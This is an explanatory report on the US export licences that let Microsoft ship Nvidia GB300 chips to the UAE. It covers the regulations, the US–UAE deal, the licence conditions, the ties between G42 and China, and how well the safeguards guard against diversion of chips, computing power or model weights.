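# US export licences for Microsoft's Nvidia GB300 chips in the United Arab Emirates

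## Why Microsoft needed a licence, and the US–UAE agreement behind it

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department granted Microsoft export licences to ship GB300 chips, then the most advanced that the American chipmaker Nvidia sold, to data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The US government requires such licences before a company may send certain goods to certain places. Microsoft disclosed the approval on 3 November 2025, in a blog post about its spending in the UAE. Nobody has published the licences themselves, so the public record consists of US regulations and press releases, Microsoft's statements, and what unnamed people told reporters.

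The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI because they do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. A data centre links thousands of them together. Developers use them for training, which means adjusting a model against large amounts of data until it works well, and for inference, which means running a finished model for users, as when a chatbot answers a question. Microsoft says it uses its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, along with its own Copilot assistants. That is mostly inference, though the same hardware can also train models.

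Microsoft's partner in the UAE is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres. G42 is closely tied to the Emirati state. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the UAE's ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold stakes in it. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

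### How an export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and decides on licences under them. The EAR cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS and names the other parties: the purchaser, any intermediate consignee who handles the goods on the way, the ultimate consignee who receives them, and the end users. A BIS rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, also uses these terms. BIS estimates that filing takes about half an hour. It then reviews the application under its policy for that kind of item and destination. A "presumption of approval"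 means that BIS will grant the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse, and a "presumption of denial" means the reverse.

Approval usually comes with conditions. G42 showed some of its own paperwork to CSIS, a Washington think tank that sent a delegation to the UAE in late 2024. CSIS's study *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that the licence requirements in that paperwork included inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring, limits on dealing with companies on a US blacklist, and a duty to tell BIS about any breach.

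Microsoft needed an export licence even though the chips were for its own data centres, because the requirement applied to the destination regardless of who owned the chips.

### Why the rules covered the UAE

The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Until July 2026 the UAE was in Group B, which makes a number of licence exemptions available, and also in D:3 and D:4, which remove many of them. D:3 reflects concerns about chemical and biological weapons and D:4 concerns about missile technology, and neither relates to AI. According to the Federal Register notice, for example, an American company could not use the normal exemption for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at a UAE trade show.

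The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. In the summer of 2023, the US government told Nvidia that it also needed licences to send some of its A100 and H100 chips, two older generations, to certain other customers and regions. These included "some countries in the Middle East", according to a company filing quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia, AMD* (2023). Nvidia did not name the countries.

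The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, required a licence for advanced chips going to any destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while the two A groups cover closer partners. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither A group.

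The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it had extended its controls so far beyond China in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It cited reports that countries of concern had used third countries to obtain or access restricted chips, and it wanted to see where the chips were going. Its underlying concern was military use, because AI running on such chips can speed up battlefield planning and help with signals intelligence and jamming.

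The 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for countries like the UAE, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Microsoft's applications should therefore have been easy, but the process was slow. A senior Microsoft representative told the CSIS delegation that the Chinese technology company Huawei was exploiting the slow American approvals "to the extreme" in its sales effort.

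### The AI Diffusion Rule and its end

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration announced a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), advanced chips would have needed authorisation almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies. The UAE was in the middle tier, where each country would have had a fixed allocation. BIS would have presumed approval up to that amount and refused applications beyond it.

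According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the default allocation was 790 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 50,000 H100 chips per country. A government could double its allocation by making security commitments to Washington. Large American cloud companies could apply through a separate route, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their controlled chips in any one middle-tier country.

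Microsoft lobbied against this. In February 2025 it published *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, which asked the new administration to scrap the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft argued that customers who could not count on future supply would turn to China. It stood to gain from sales in those countries, but the administration later made much the same argument.

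The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it later.

Exports to the UAE remained restricted after the announcement. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that it neither formally repealed the Diffusion Rule nor changed earlier licence requirements. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS enforced only part of it, and the announcement did not make clear which part. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country still needed licences wherever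 they operated. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, added to the confusion, although that office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

In its July 2026 rule, BIS said that, consistent with its 2025 announcement, it was enforcing the chip licence requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in a favoured A group, and for companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The UAE was still in D:4 in September 2025, so Microsoft needed a licence.

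### Microsoft's path into the UAE

Microsoft says its AI push in the United Arab Emirates began in 2023 and that the US and UAE governments encouraged it. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, after consulting both governments.

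The stake is a small part of Microsoft's spending in the UAE. The company said it had spent just over $7.3 billion there by the end of 2025, including more than $4.6 billion on data centres, and it planned to bring the total to $15.2 billion by the end of 2029.

According to the CSIS study, the UAE appealed to Microsoft because it had abundant energy and could build quickly. Microsoft wanted capacity spread around the world, and expected to earn more from inference than from renting out chips for training. Executives told the delegation that G42 and Khazna, a data centre developer in which G42 held 60 per cent, were building three sites for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. Together these would hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100 chips. Microsoft owned part of G42, which was also its customer.

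Chips for those sites needed licences, and Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain any for the UAE under the Biden administration. According to CSIS, which relied on press reports, the US approved H100 shipments to a Microsoft-operated facility in late 2024.

### The partnership of May 2025

President Donald Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, and the two governments announced an agreement on AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* establishes a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" and provides for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, as part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster that must meet "robust US security standards". The governments also promise to make Emirati investment in the United States easier and to set up a working group within 30 days. The framework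 contains no number of chips and no promise of licences. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same text under the same title, dated 16 May 2025.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus over 10 square miles and operate it with several American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. Only American "hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest cloud services) and other approved cloud providers could use the computing power. At 5 gigawatts, the campus would have about thirty times the capacity of the three sites under construction for Microsoft. The first 500 megawatts come online in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*.

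According to the White House, the UAE committed in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. GDN Online reported then that the White House had not explained how the investments would reach that total, and that some of the deals were old ones. The total is hard to reconcile with Emirati direct investment in the United States, which stood at $35 billion in 2023 by the White House's own figures. Under the AI agreement, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE also committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. Neither of these commitments is in the agreement's four published paragraphs, which suggests that the signed text is longer than the public one.

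The best-known figure, 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, has no official source. Two unnamed people gave it to Reuters just before the signing, in a report that Malay Mail carried. The draft they described would run until at least 2027, and perhaps 2030, with a fifth of the chips going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. G42's share alone would have been three or four times the computing power available to the whole country under the Diffusion Rule. The sources also said the terms could still change, opposition inside the US government was growing, and a working group would later decide what counted as an advanced chip. A Bloomberg report in Fortune, *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), gave the same annual figure, also from unnamed people while talks continued. When the agreement came out, Reuters noted in KSL's *UAE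 deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had mentioned greater access to chips.

Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department cleared G42 in November 2025 to receive computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s. That is about a third of the 100,000 a year in the draft, if both figures count chips the same way. The half-million figure is best read as a ceiling that the negotiators discussed.

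### What each side wanted

The Trump administration's main argument was that blanket restrictions would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said that export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed that American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. CSIS found that the Biden administration had reasoned similarly when it offered chips with conditions attached to win back influence. The two administrations differed more over how many chips to allow than over what they wanted to achieve.

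The strength of this argument depends on how good the Chinese alternative is. Emirati officials told the delegation that they were willing to give up Chinese AI technology because they thought American technology was better, and China could not make advanced chips in large numbers. This suggests that the UAE had no other source of computing power on this scale in 2025. But the country had already chosen Chinese suppliers for its 5G mobile networks, and might do so again if the American lead shrank. Microsoft officials claimed that early approval would "lock" the UAE into American systems, since switching is costly. The researchers were sceptical, because G42 has the money and engineers to work with several suppliers and was already doing so.

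The UAE wanted the computing power to help it get 20 per cent of its non-oil economy from AI by 2031, a target that government strategists described to CSIS. It also wanted a better classification under US export rules. One official complained that D:4 status, which Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen shared, meant being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". Officials also objected that the US government had never told them what a country must do to move up. The UAE got its upgrade in July 2026.

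The agreement did not help Microsoft at first, because each shipment still needed a licence and licences were slow to arrive. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reported Smith as saying that the company had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said. The May agreement's role in that approval is uncertain. In October, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that a batch of licences for Oracle and other American customers came under the agreement's terms. Microsoft's announcement credited updated safeguards and did not mention the agreement.

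## What the licences allow and the conditions attached

On 3 November 2025, Microsoft described two sets of licences. Those from the Biden administration had allowed it to build up a mix of Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 chips in the UAE with the combined computing power of 21,500 A100s. The licences of September 2025 allowed it to ship GB300s with the power of another 60,400 A100s. Companies use these "A100-equivalents" to add up the computing power of different generations of chips. Microsoft did not say how many GB300s the licences covered or how it converted them to A100-equivalents.

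Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE from 2023 to 2029. Just over half of that was still to be spent, including more than $5.5 billion on data centres and cloud infrastructure.

Microsoft says the chips serve public bodies, businesses and consumers across the UAE, partly through G42. CSIS heard that one likely customer, G42's healthcare company M42, was working on a state-backed genome project and had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024. Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data inside the country, so M42 needs local computing power.

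In a "60 Minutes" interview that CBS broadcast the day before the announcement, President Trump seemed to rule out such exports. Asked about sales to China, he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, pointed out the apparent contradiction. The remark is a poor guide to the policy, because the Commerce Department had already licensed GB300s for the UAE and approved many more later that month.

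### How many GB300s this means

The same story, like many others, misreported the 60,400 A100-equivalents as "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips". The real number is probably several thousand, because one GB300 processor has the computing power of many A100s, though the exact ratio depends on the number format used.

Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, measured in bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second and each GPU in a GB300 system at about 2,500 trillion. It lists the same GB300 GPU at 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which the A100's successors adopted for running trained models cheaply.

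BIS's measure, total processing performance, allows for this. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits, and takes the highest result that the chip reaches in any format:

- For the A100, 312 × 16 gives 4,992.
- For the GB300 GPU, 2,500 × 16 gives 40,000 and 15,000 × 4 gives 60,000, so BIS would use 60,000.

On BIS's measure, one GB300 GPU equals about 12 A100s, so the licences cover roughly 5,000 GB300 GPUs. If Microsoft instead compared the chips at 16-bit precision, the ratio is 8 to 1 and the licences cover about 7,500. Strictly, a "GB300" is a module that joins two of these GPUs to an ordinary processor, so counting modules would halve both totals.

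Microsoft's first GB300 cluster, which it built for OpenAI, has over 4,600 GPUs, according to NVIDIA. The September licences would cover one cluster of that size and some additional chips.

Together, the old and new licences cover chips equivalent to 81,900 A100s, 3.8 times the earlier stock. Semafor wrote that the approval was "nearly tripling" Microsoft's computing power in the country, probably counting only the new chips, which have 2.8 times the computing power of the earlier stock.

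This is small compared with Microsoft's plans. By BIS's measure, 81,900 A100s equal about 26,000 H100s, while the three sites that executives described to CSIS were to hold nearly 100,000. The September licences alone come to a little under 40 per cent of the default allocation the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole country.

### The approvals for Oracle and G42

The licences for Oracle and other American customers that Bloomberg reported in October 2025 covered several billion dollars' worth of chips. According to Hawkins in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, neither these licences nor Microsoft's extended to Emirati companies such as G42.

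G42 was still waiting for its own licences in early November. Smith told Semafor that "the day should come" when it got them, but nobody could predict when. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

If the department was counting GPUs, G42's approval covered five to seven times as much computing power as Microsoft's September licences, depending on the number format. G42 is Microsoft's Emirati partner, and its links to China had worried Washington. G42 (2025) said the approval would speed up projects including Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster it is building for OpenAI. The chips approved for G42 are separate from those Microsoft may import under its own licences.

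### What Microsoft has delivered

Microsoft does not appear to have announced that its GB300s have arrived in the UAE or that it has switched them on. After the November disclosure, Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reported that Microsoft would receive the chips "in the coming months" and install them in its own data centres.

In late 2024 G42 told the CSIS delegation that it would open Microsoft's two 30-megawatt centres by the end of 2025 and the 100-megawatt centre, in the emirate of Ajman, by the end of 2026. According to MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects*, the developer expected to complete the first phase at Ajman in December 2026. But Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a market-research page, reports that Microsoft would start up a first 30 megawatts there shortly after February 2026. Microsoft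 might have planned to move into part of the site early, or one of the dates might be wrong.

Two days after disclosing the licences, Microsoft and G42 announced a further 200 megawatts of data centre capacity, which Khazna would build. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft and G42 unveil major data centre expansion* (2025) reported that the new facilities should begin operating before the end of 2026. According to Blackridge Research, the companies had not confirmed the facilities' locations as of April 2026.

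The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, made the programme harder to track. Attacks hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. In September 2026 Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was keeping all its pre-war investment plans and adding to them. It plans to invest more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to the interview in Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Smith would not break this total down by country or project, partly for security reasons, so a public count of the GB300s in use seems unlikely soon.

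### The unpublished terms of September 2025

Microsoft called the conditions on the GB300 licences "updated and stringent technology safeguards" in its announcement. Hawkins quoted Smith as speaking of "very strict conditions", and Smith told Semafor that the company had worked to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements. These descriptions all come from Microsoft, which had to satisfy the conditions, and none is specific enough to test.

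BIS enforces the licence conditions. An exporter that breaks one, even an unpublished one, violates the EAR. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can revoke the licence, bar the company from exporting, and impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For thousands of GB300s, twice the transaction value would be far larger. Wilful violations are crimes, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to 20 years.

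It is less clear how BIS would find out about a breach. When the Commerce Department approved G42's and Humain's purchases, it said BIS would monitor both companies' compliance "on an ongoing basis". Microsoft's announcement contains no such detail about its own licences.

### What sources said about the 2024 licence

More is known about the 2024 licence, which covers a facility that Microsoft operates in the UAE. One source said the US government approved it that September. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* describes its terms, citing unnamed people who could not confirm the type of chip. Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

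Two of the sources said that Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries in group D:5, which includes China, and anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people subject to special export restrictions. The ban covered the Chinese government, people physically in China, and staff of any organisation headquartered there. A third source said it also applied to individuals under Treasury Department sanctions.

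Axios described this as a ban on access to "the facility". The ban probably extended to using the chips over a network, since that is the only way somebody in China could access a data centre in the UAE.

The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from D:5 countries, according to two of the sources. If the access ban stopped those people from using the chips themselves, the training ban would mainly affect permitted customers training models for Chinese companies.

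Microsoft had to apply both bans, so it was the first to check compliance. It would have needed to know where its users were, whom they worked for and whom they were training models for. G42 showed CSIS licence paperwork that provided for inspections and a report to BIS if something went wrong. A breach would have exposed Microsoft to the same legal penalties as in 2025.

Some of these terms may well have carried over into the September 2025 licences. Microsoft's use of "updated" implies that others changed, but no source has said which.

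### The contract between Microsoft and G42

A third set of conditions comes from the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, whose text is not public either. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, a May 2024 Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, said the agreement required each company to give security assurances to its own government. At that time the two governments had no direct agreement on transferring the technology.

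Microsoft says that the contract commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on customers. The known details are these:

- **Customers.** G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology, and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it, Microsoft executives told Reuters.
- **Surveillance.** G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries. CSIS took this from a Semafor report of September 2024.
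- **Security.** The same report said that the data centres used military-grade encryption and that US Defense Department contractors audited them for weaknesses China could exploit.
- **Changes in the law.** G42 must follow US regulations as they evolve.

The limit on surveillance addresses a real concern, because G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that took part in hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists. Compliance with the limit is hard to check. The audits that Semafor described looked for security weaknesses, and no source names anyone besides Microsoft who would look for misuse by G42 or its customers. G42 executives told CSIS that Core42's software encrypts customers' data so that foreign governments cannot read it. If this works as described, it would also make surveillance harder for outsiders to detect.

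Microsoft had not settled its plans for physical security when Smith spoke to Reuters in May 2024. He was concerned about model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. At the time, nobody could keep weights encrypted while a model was running. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre for the chips and weights, with restricted entry. It has not said whether it built one.

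If G42 breaks the contract, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft says it could then seize G42's assets in many countries. Arbitration in London avoids the Emirati courts, which matters because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

Enforcement depends on Microsoft, which is a weakness because Microsoft would have to punish a company that it part-owns, that buys its cloud services and whose subsidiary builds its data centres. Microsoft did have a strong reason to be strict in 2025, because it needed BIS's approval for every further shipment. But the published accounts do not mention any right for the US government to enforce the contract directly.

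Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, complained in May 2024 that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the arrangement, and doubted that the safeguards would stop Chinese espionage. Microsoft says that it consulted members and staff of both parties while drafting the agreement and made changes at their suggestion. Both accounts can be true, since McCaul was complaining about briefings from the government rather than from Microsoft.

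### What visitors saw at one data centre

CSIS researchers are among the few outsiders to have described the inside of one of Microsoft's Emirati data centres. In October 2024 they toured a 21-megawatt centre that G42 and Khazna had built for the company. The UAE's embassy in Washington helped arrange the trip's meetings and suggested people to see, though the delegation could refuse. The Emirati government paid for some members' travel and accommodation but, according to CSIS, did not fund the study or have any say in its contents.

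G42 told the visiting researchers that it had adopted over 100 controls from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on top of what its licences required. One executive complained that compliance was so expensive that G42 was losing customers to less careful competitors. The researchers judged that the security measures looked like normal commercial practice and that G42's claims were plausible, but said they could not fully verify those claims. They left open whether ordinary commercial security is enough against a state such as China.

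Their visit also came eleven months before the GB300 licences, so it is decent evidence that the basic controls existed in 2024 but weak evidence about how Microsoft protects its newer chips.

G42 has since described a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, for the American chips that it runs itself. G42 says it developed the system with guidance from both governments, and that it includes staff screening, access controls, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated equipment from the rest. In 2026 G42 announced plans to add checks on each chip's location and cryptographic tracking of how customers use the computing power. It gave no completion date, and the plans do not show what Microsoft must do under its own licences.

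## How the chips could benefit China, and how far the safeguards answer this

China could benefit from the chips in four ways, only one of which requires moving them. Someone could remove the chips and resell them, and critics often warn that they could end up in China. Chinese users could also access the chips' computing power over a network, hackers or insiders could copy the AI models that run on them, or a partner such as G42 could pass on technology and know-how. These risks call for different safeguards, because guards who can prevent the theft of a server can't stop customers in China from using it remotely.

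### Removal and resale

The chip smuggling that US prosecutors have uncovered tends to start with a dishonest buyer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies, false paperwork and Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Microsoft both buys the chips and runs the data centres, so a smuggler would have to take them from the company in transit, from the data centres, or when it disposes of old equipment.

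The known safeguards are most convincing against theft. GB300s are hard to steal because Nvidia's main GB300 system is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs that weighs more than a tonne, and Microsoft's engineers would notice if one were disconnected from the network. Officials can also use the inspections and record-keeping set out in G42's licence paperwork to check the machines in a building against the export records.

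### Remote access

A forbidden user could benefit from a chip that never leaves a guarded building, because cloud customers use the hardware remotely. A Chinese developer could send its training data to a data centre in the UAE, train a model on the chips there, and download the result, which would fit on a few hard drives. Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border, but in this case only data would cross.

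The main safeguard is checking who the customers are. Microsoft would presumably turn away a Chinese company that applied under its own name, since the 2024 licence reportedly barred such users. It is harder to catch an intermediary, such as a company in a permitted country that rents the chips for a Chinese client. Microsoft also depends partly on G42's checks, because G42's cloud business, Core42, builds services on Azure for its own customers.

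Microsoft could notice some misuse without reading anyone's data, because training a large model keeps many chips busy together for weeks, while answering users' questions produces a more irregular load. But usage records don't show whom a model is for. CSIS warned that existing security frameworks may not adequately cover this kind of monitoring. Such a breach might never be discovered, because nothing goes missing.

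Even a small share of the computing power could have been valuable to a hidden customer when Microsoft was building up its earlier chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Five per cent of the computing power that Microsoft's licences cover in the UAE could do the same work in about three months. Leading models now take far more computing power to train, so a hidden customer would need a larger share, which would be easier to notice.

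BIS tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026. It required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to an Al Jazeera report on ChinaTechNews, *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

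The UAE is not among the five countries, but this is only mildly reassuring. BIS may have judged the Emirati safeguards to be better, or it may not have wanted to reverse the favourable treatment it had given the UAE four months earlier.

### Theft of model weights

To run models in the UAE, Microsoft presumably keeps copies of their weights there. A hacker might steal the weights over the network, or an employee might copy them. The thief could then run the models on other chips without paying the developers or following their rules.

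The reported safeguards are encryption, restricted entry and security audits. Stolen files would be copied, leaving the originals in place, so the signs of a theft would be indirect, such as an unusually large data transfer out of the building or an unexplained entry in the access logs.

These safeguards would probably not stop a capable state. CSIS noted that ordinary data centre security mostly addresses privacy and cybercrime. It cited an analysis by RAND, an American research institute, which found that protecting model weights takes much stronger security than AI companies and cloud providers had, in the United States or the UAE. Chinese spies could also attack a data centre in Virginia, so keeping the chips in the United States would not remove the risk.

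Putting the chips in the UAE adds risks from local staff and contractors, and from a government with close ties to China. The two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024. In Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*, two unnamed former US officials made the more serious claim that around 2020 the US government had concluded that Chinese military personnel were at a base in Abu Dhabi. They did not explain how the government reached that conclusion, and the Emirati embassy did not respond to the outlet. None of this concerns data centres directly, but it helps explain why some officials distrust the UAE with sensitive technology.

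### Technology passed on by a partner

By building Microsoft's data centres and developing software on Azure, G42 could learn a good deal about designing and running large AI systems. It could share that knowledge with Chinese partners without transferring any chips.

In a July 2024 letter, two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked US intelligence agencies to assess the risk of "research and engineering advancements", as well as hardware, reaching China through the partnership (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024).

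The main safeguard is G42's contract with Microsoft, which reportedly limits what G42 may share. But Microsoft can only punish a breach it learns of, and an inventory check would not detect information that engineers shared in conversation. Microsoft would probably need a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to discover such a breach.

### The evidence on G42 and China

Before Microsoft invested in G42, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) alleged in a letter to the commerce secretary on 3 January that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was involved with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that materially supported China's military. The committee's chairman at the time, Mike Gallagher, wrote that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI. He named Microsoft among the American companies whose technology was at "significant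 risk" of diversion to G42's Chinese affiliates, and asked the Commerce Department to consider blacklisting G42 and 13 related companies.

The letter cites press reports for some of these claims. Its central claim, about Xiao's network, relies on documents the committee reviewed but did not attach, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The letter describes a risk of diversion but does not identify any controlled chip that G42 passed to China.

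In *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*, Cabral (2024) reported that G42 denied links with the Chinese government and military, and said its partnerships with some Chinese companies were normal for a global technology business. Xiao said that since 2022 G42's strategy had been to align with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with G42's own statement to CSIS that it sold its stakes in ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and two other Chinese technology companies only in November 2023.

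G42 has also made changes that are easier to verify. It told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, including Huawei equipment, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and seen workers remove and discard the Huawei machines. Microsoft is not neutral, because it wanted the deal to succeed, but its account is specific and firsthand.

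Removing Huawei's equipment reduces the chance that the company could use it to spy on a data centre, but does little about cloud customers who hide their identity. CSIS found it odd that China had not publicly objected to the removal, since it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps, and wondered whether China and the UAE had a quiet understanding.

The sale of G42's Chinese investments is less convincing. Gallagher welcomed it in February 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), and G42's investment fund said it had sold everything it held in China. But that July Bloomberg (2024), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman,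 also oversees Lunate. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment.

G42 no longer owns the ByteDance shares, but the man with most influence over G42 still controls them. He therefore kept a financial interest in Chinese technology, which Washington had wanted G42 to give up, although the stake does not give ByteDance access to Microsoft's chips. The terms of G42's promise to the US government are secret, so it isn't clear whether transferring the shares broke them.

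McCaul and Moolenaar went further in a letter sent two days after Bloomberg's report. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were working to evade US export controls, but named none of them. The committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) was more measured, saying the deal could be "very positive for America" but could also open a "backdoor" to China.

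The most serious allegation came on 25 October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, and that China's military had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. According to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, two of the Financial Times's sources said the technology included software to optimise a missile's flight. An india.com article, *Big Expose* (2025), put the total number of sources at six.

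All of these sources were unnamed, and the intelligence is not public. The Financial Times said it was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources with questionable motives, according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

If the report is accurate, this is the closest known precedent for a partner passing on technology. The public learned of it three years after the intelligence agencies did, which shows how slowly such a case can surface. But the events took place before Microsoft invested, and these accounts don't describe the technology as American or as coming from Microsoft.

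Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls, called the report unconfirmed. In FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), he still urged the government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE and possibly revoking existing licences. Less than four weeks after the Financial Times story, the Commerce Department approved G42's own chips.

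A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, suggests that US officials may have gone ahead because they judged that they could manage G42's links to China. US intelligence believed that China was trying to use its relationship with G42 to obtain American technology. A CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 reportedly hinted to Emirati officials what the problems were so that they could fix them, and Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks.

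### Whether diversion has happened

No court case, official statement or news report appears to document diversion from Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. This is reasonably good evidence that nobody has removed chips in large numbers, because Microsoft and US inspectors would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against remote access or theft of model weights, which can go undetected. If Microsoft found a breach, the reported licence terms would require it to tell BIS but not the public.

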